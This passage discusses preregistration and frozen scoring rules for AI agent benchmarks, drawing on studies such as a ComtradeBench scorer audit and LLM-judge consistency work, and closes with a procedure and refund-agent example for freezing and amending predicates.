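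Gelman and Loken discuss a study of men's arm size and their views on redistributing wealth. In the American data, the effect the researchers were looking for became significant only after they removed two questionnaire items that correlated poorly with the rest. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but the decisions still depend on the data. A benchmark author who drops two tasks as "unreliable" after seeing the results makes a similar decision.

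They add that these choices matter much less when real differences are large, samples are large, and measurements are precise. If one agent passes 80% of 500 tasks and another passes 40%, no sensible change to the name rule will reverse their order.

Instead of preregistering, an author could report all ten rules and require each to reach the 0.5% level, which keeps the overall chance of a false winner at or below 5% however correlated the rules are. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues more generally that preregistration is not necessary for valid statistical inference. But the stricter threshold works only if the list of rules is complete, including those the author would have considered if the runs had looked different, so it is much easier to choose one rule beforehand.

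### The debate in language research

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, made the case for preregistration in the study of language technology. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. Under their proposal, researchers answer a list of questions before starting a study and store the answers on a website that records the date. The questions include what data they will use, how they will measure output quality and how they will analyse the results. For an analysis of errors, researchers also say how they will sample outputs, how many people will judge them and whether the error categories are fixed.

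Researchers may depart from the plan if they report each change and the reason for it. They can also explore data without a plan if they label that work exploratory and don't present it as a test of a hypothesis they already had.

van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge an objection from Gelman and Loken themselves, who wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses before looking at data. This resembles the problem of criteria drift. Their answer is to explore first and then preregister a second study on new data, such as a fresh test set.

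Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, present the debate as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Several of the objections apply to agent evaluations:

- Researchers can look at the data first and register a plan afterwards. This is especially easy when the field keeps reusing the same public datasets.
- People who have publicly committed to a hypothesis may interpret the results more generously to protect their reputations.
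- A strict plan may encourage worse behaviour. Suppose two researchers expect the same method to win, and it loses. One reports the method that won as if she had expected it to. The other keeps trying datasets until his favourite wins. The first does less harm, so a plan should let researchers relabel their work as exploratory instead of pushing them to rescue the original hypothesis.
- Guarding against false findings also means missing some true ones, and the paperwork slows everyone down.

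Søgaard and colleagues want to limit preregistration to research where mistakes are costly, such as systems that support medical or legal decisions. They mean a demanding form in which reviewers approve the plan before the study starts. For an agent evaluation, the author can simply save a few files in a public place before the runs. This seems worthwhile whenever other people will use the score to choose an agent, but unnecessary for the dozens of informal tests a developer runs in a week.

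Evidence that preregistration changes results is weaker than its supporters might expect. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. Researchers chose whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison is a reason not to treat preregistration as a guarantee of quality.

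### A frozen scorer that accepted invented records

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent downloads trade records page by page from a deliberately unreliable service, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the rest with a log and a short description of the data.

The benchmark's scorer is a program that awards points for six qualities, but it never compares the records with the true ones. For "correctness", it checks the number of rows against the number the agent reported. The researchers tested it with three prepared submissions:

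| Submission | Benchmark's score | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |
| Invented records in the right format | 0.987 | 0 |
| No records, but a tidy log | 0.648 | 0 |

On 17 June 2026, the researchers froze a plan for an experiment with this benchmark. They expected agents to do worse when the service became less reliable as the agents progressed than when the same average level of disruption was spread evenly throughout. The plan specified the benchmark's own scorer and an agent design that left every decision to the model. The hypothesis would be confirmed if at least one leading reasoning model did significantly worse when the service became less reliable.

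They then departed from the plan in two ways. First, software took over most of the work, and the model decided only whether to retry or skip a page after a fault. Second, the researchers measured coverage, the share of the true records that the agent had fetched. Duplicates and summary rows don't affect coverage, although the researchers had predicted in the plan that these would cause much of the harm.

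Retries were not penalized, so a model could lower its score only by skipping a page, and no model did so in any of the 120 runs. The average difference between the two conditions was zero for all three models. A simulation had estimated a 99.8% chance of detecting a large effect, but it assumed that such an effect could change the score.

The researchers disclosed the departures and repeated the experiment with the planned agent design and scorer. The differences below are on a scale from 0 to 1, and a positive number means the model did worse when the service deteriorated.

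| Model | Difference on the planned scorer | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.005 | 0.386 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.016 | 0.167 |
| GPT-5 | 0.011 | 0.034 |

GPT-5's result confirmed the hypothesis under the frozen rule. But when the researchers compared the records from the same runs with the correct records, GPT-5's accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions. The whole effect came from points that didn't depend on whether the records were right.

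The rule also gave the hypothesis more than one chance to succeed. A standard correction for testing even two models would have required a p-value below 0.025. A preregistered plan can therefore still have the multiple-comparison problem that preregistration is meant to prevent.

Zhang and colleagues report in one place that the hypothesis was confirmed under the planned scorer, and in another that the preregistered result was null. Readers can resolve this discrepancy only because the team published both the plan and the departures from it. Freezing the scorer let readers see what changed, but it could not ensure that the scorer was valid.

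In an exploratory follow-up outside the faithful rerun, the researchers limited agents to eight requests. They cut this limit by three partway through, but only when the service was deteriorating. All three models now did worse with the deteriorating service, by 0.046 to 0.087. This might look like evidence that models cope badly with growing pressure.

The researchers then tried a simple program, with no language model, that always retried after a fault. It did worse by 0.096, a larger difference than for any of the models. The cut had left exactly five requests for five pages, so every fault lost the agent a page whether it retried or skipped. The experiment mostly measured the size of the budget. With four spare requests after the cut, the difference almost disappeared. An author can run a simple program like this, as well as a do-nothing run, before freezing a predicate.

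### An amendment made before the results

Sunkavalli (2026) handled changes to a plan more successfully in *LLM Judges as Raters*, in which 12 judge models scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Sunkavalli froze the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores, then amended them once in response to independent reviews of the plan.

The reviewers had read only the text of the plan. Sunkavalli had seen summary results from a 30-essay pilot, but had not computed any statistics on the main data or started collecting the English scores. The amendment could therefore reflect the pilot, but not which hypotheses the main results supported.

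One hypothesis was that correcting for how harshly each judge marks would change the ranking of the judges. After the correction, 16 pairs of judges swapped places, which might have looked like a finding. The planned test compared the largest swap with those that random corrections produced across all 66 pairs. The largest swap was 0.029 on the agreement scale, far below the threshold of 0.107, so Sunkavalli reported that the test did not support the hypothesis.

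The plan still had gaps. It predicted that judges would be as accurate as a second human marker, but didn't specify how many of the four English essay sets this had to hold for. The best judge was that accurate on one. Sunkavalli disclosed both possible readings and chose the stricter one, under which the prediction failed.

Another test measured whether a judge's general impression of an essay influenced its marks for separate qualities more than a human marker's did. The judges narrowly exceeded the planned margin, but a later check, in which judges and people marked the same essays on the same qualities, suggested the opposite. Sunkavalli acknowledges that a clear failure on the original test might not have prompted the second check. Even a researcher who discloses everything may look harder for errors in some results than in others.

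A log lists every departure from the preregistered plan that affected a claim. For example, Sunkavalli changed the human scores used for comparison in the general-impression test, and the log entry records that this happened before any of the judges' results for that test existed. Without that detail, a reader couldn't tell a correction from a choice made to improve the result.

Readers have to rely partly on Sunkavalli's word for the date of the original plan, because he kept it in a version-control system he controlled and uploaded it to a public registry only after collecting the data. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, shows that the two copies are identical but not when he wrote the first.

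The study also shows why a frozen predicate needs to specify the exact version of the judge. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. The provider withdrew another judge partway through the study. Sunkavalli found that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays would usually detect four of the five version changes he examined, but detecting the smallest change would take about 100 essays.

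### A threshold that no judge could reach

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, wanted to know whether a judge model could tell from part of a written solution whether the final answer would be right. Their plan required them to first show that the judge gave consistent results. They tried two kinds of judge, and neither passed.

With the first, repeated rankings of the same solutions had to have a median correlation of at least 0.90, but the median was 0.40. With the second, the researchers sent 100 requests and repeated them exactly the next day. The judge had to return the same ranking of ten solutions at least 99% of the time. It did so 78 times. The same 100 repetitions look very different under other measures:

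| Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All ten solutions in the same order | 78% |
| Same solution in first place | 95% |
| Pairs of solutions in the same order | 98.6% |

If the researchers had chosen the measure after the runs, they could have called the judge almost perfectly stable. They kept to the frozen measure and stopped. They recommend choosing a measure that matches how the study will use the rankings, so if only first place matters, the plan should require agreement on first place.

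Fixing the thresholds in advance didn't make them sensible. In the first study, about 84% of the tasks had four solutions that were either all right or all wrong, so there was little for a judge to rank. In later tests of the second judge, exact repetitions on the same day agreed only about 80% of the time, so the overnight wait had not caused the problem. Judges from four providers reached between 74% and 88%, well below 99%.

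The researchers made almost 53,000 attempts, but a pilot of about a thousand requests would have revealed both problems. They now advise measuring the judge's normal variation and then simulating the proposed test. The threshold is worth freezing only if a sound judge would pass at least 90% of the time and a faulty one at most 10%.

They also disclose that they froze part of the second study's plan after seeing two development results, and they don't call that study fully preregistered.

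A judge's answers can change even when the requests, model name and other recorded details stay the same. In addition to the judge's name and settings, a plan should therefore specify how many times to call the judge and how to combine its answers. In Zhu and Zhang's simulation, combining five rankings raised exact agreement from about 80% to 98%.

### Freezing and amending a predicate

An author can combine the lessons of these studies into a procedure:

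1. Develop the predicate on pilot runs, preferably from several agents. Keep these runs out of the final score.
2. Check that it accepts the reference solution and other valid solutions, and rejects known wrong outputs and a do-nothing run. Try a simple rule-based agent too. If the predicate uses a judge model, grade the same runs repeatedly to measure how much the verdicts vary.
3. Commit the code, thresholds, rubric, judge prompt and exact judge version. State which comparison matters, how large a difference counts, and what to do with crashed or unscored runs. Deposit the files, or at least their hash, with a service that records the date independently.
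4. Run every agent on tasks that the author did not use for development.
5. Log each later change, its reason, and what the author had already seen.
6. Regrade all runs by all agents, including those that passed.
7. Report every agent's score under both the old rule and the new one.

For the company comparing two refund agents, the frozen record might look like this:

```
Question:   Does agent A or agent B complete more refund tasks?
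Tasks:      200 new tasks, one run per agent per task
Pass:       database matches the expected state, AND
            judge answers YES to "explains any delay to the customer"
Judge:      exact model version and prompt; three calls, majority answer
Crashes:    agent crash = fail; booking-system crash = repeat once
Unscored:   a person decides, without seeing the agent's name
Winner:     95% interval for the difference excludes zero
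```

After the runs, the author discovers that the database check rejects refunds paid in two parts, although company policy allows them. The log entry might read:

```
Change 1:   accept a refund paid in two parts
Reason:     company policy allows it
Seen:       both agents' scores; 40 transcripts, 20 from each agent
Applied to: all 400 runs
```

| Rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 142 of 200 (71%) | 136 of 200 (68%) |
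| Amended | 144 of 200 (72%) | 148 of 200 (74%) |

The amended scores are better estimates of how many refunds each agent handled correctly, because the old rule rejected valid refunds. The company shouldn't keep that mistake just because it was in the plan. But the author found it by reading the runs, and there may be other mistakes whose correction would help agent A. The gaps between the agents are also small enough to be due to chance under either rule, so the company shouldn't announce that B is better on this evidence. To choose between the agents, it needs new runs of both under the amended predicate.

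Someone who wants to cheat can still write several plans and publish only the one that worked, or run the agents before writing the plan and hide that they did. van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that preregistration can't prevent this. Publishing the runs with their timestamps would make cheating harder and let other people regrade the runs with a different predicate.
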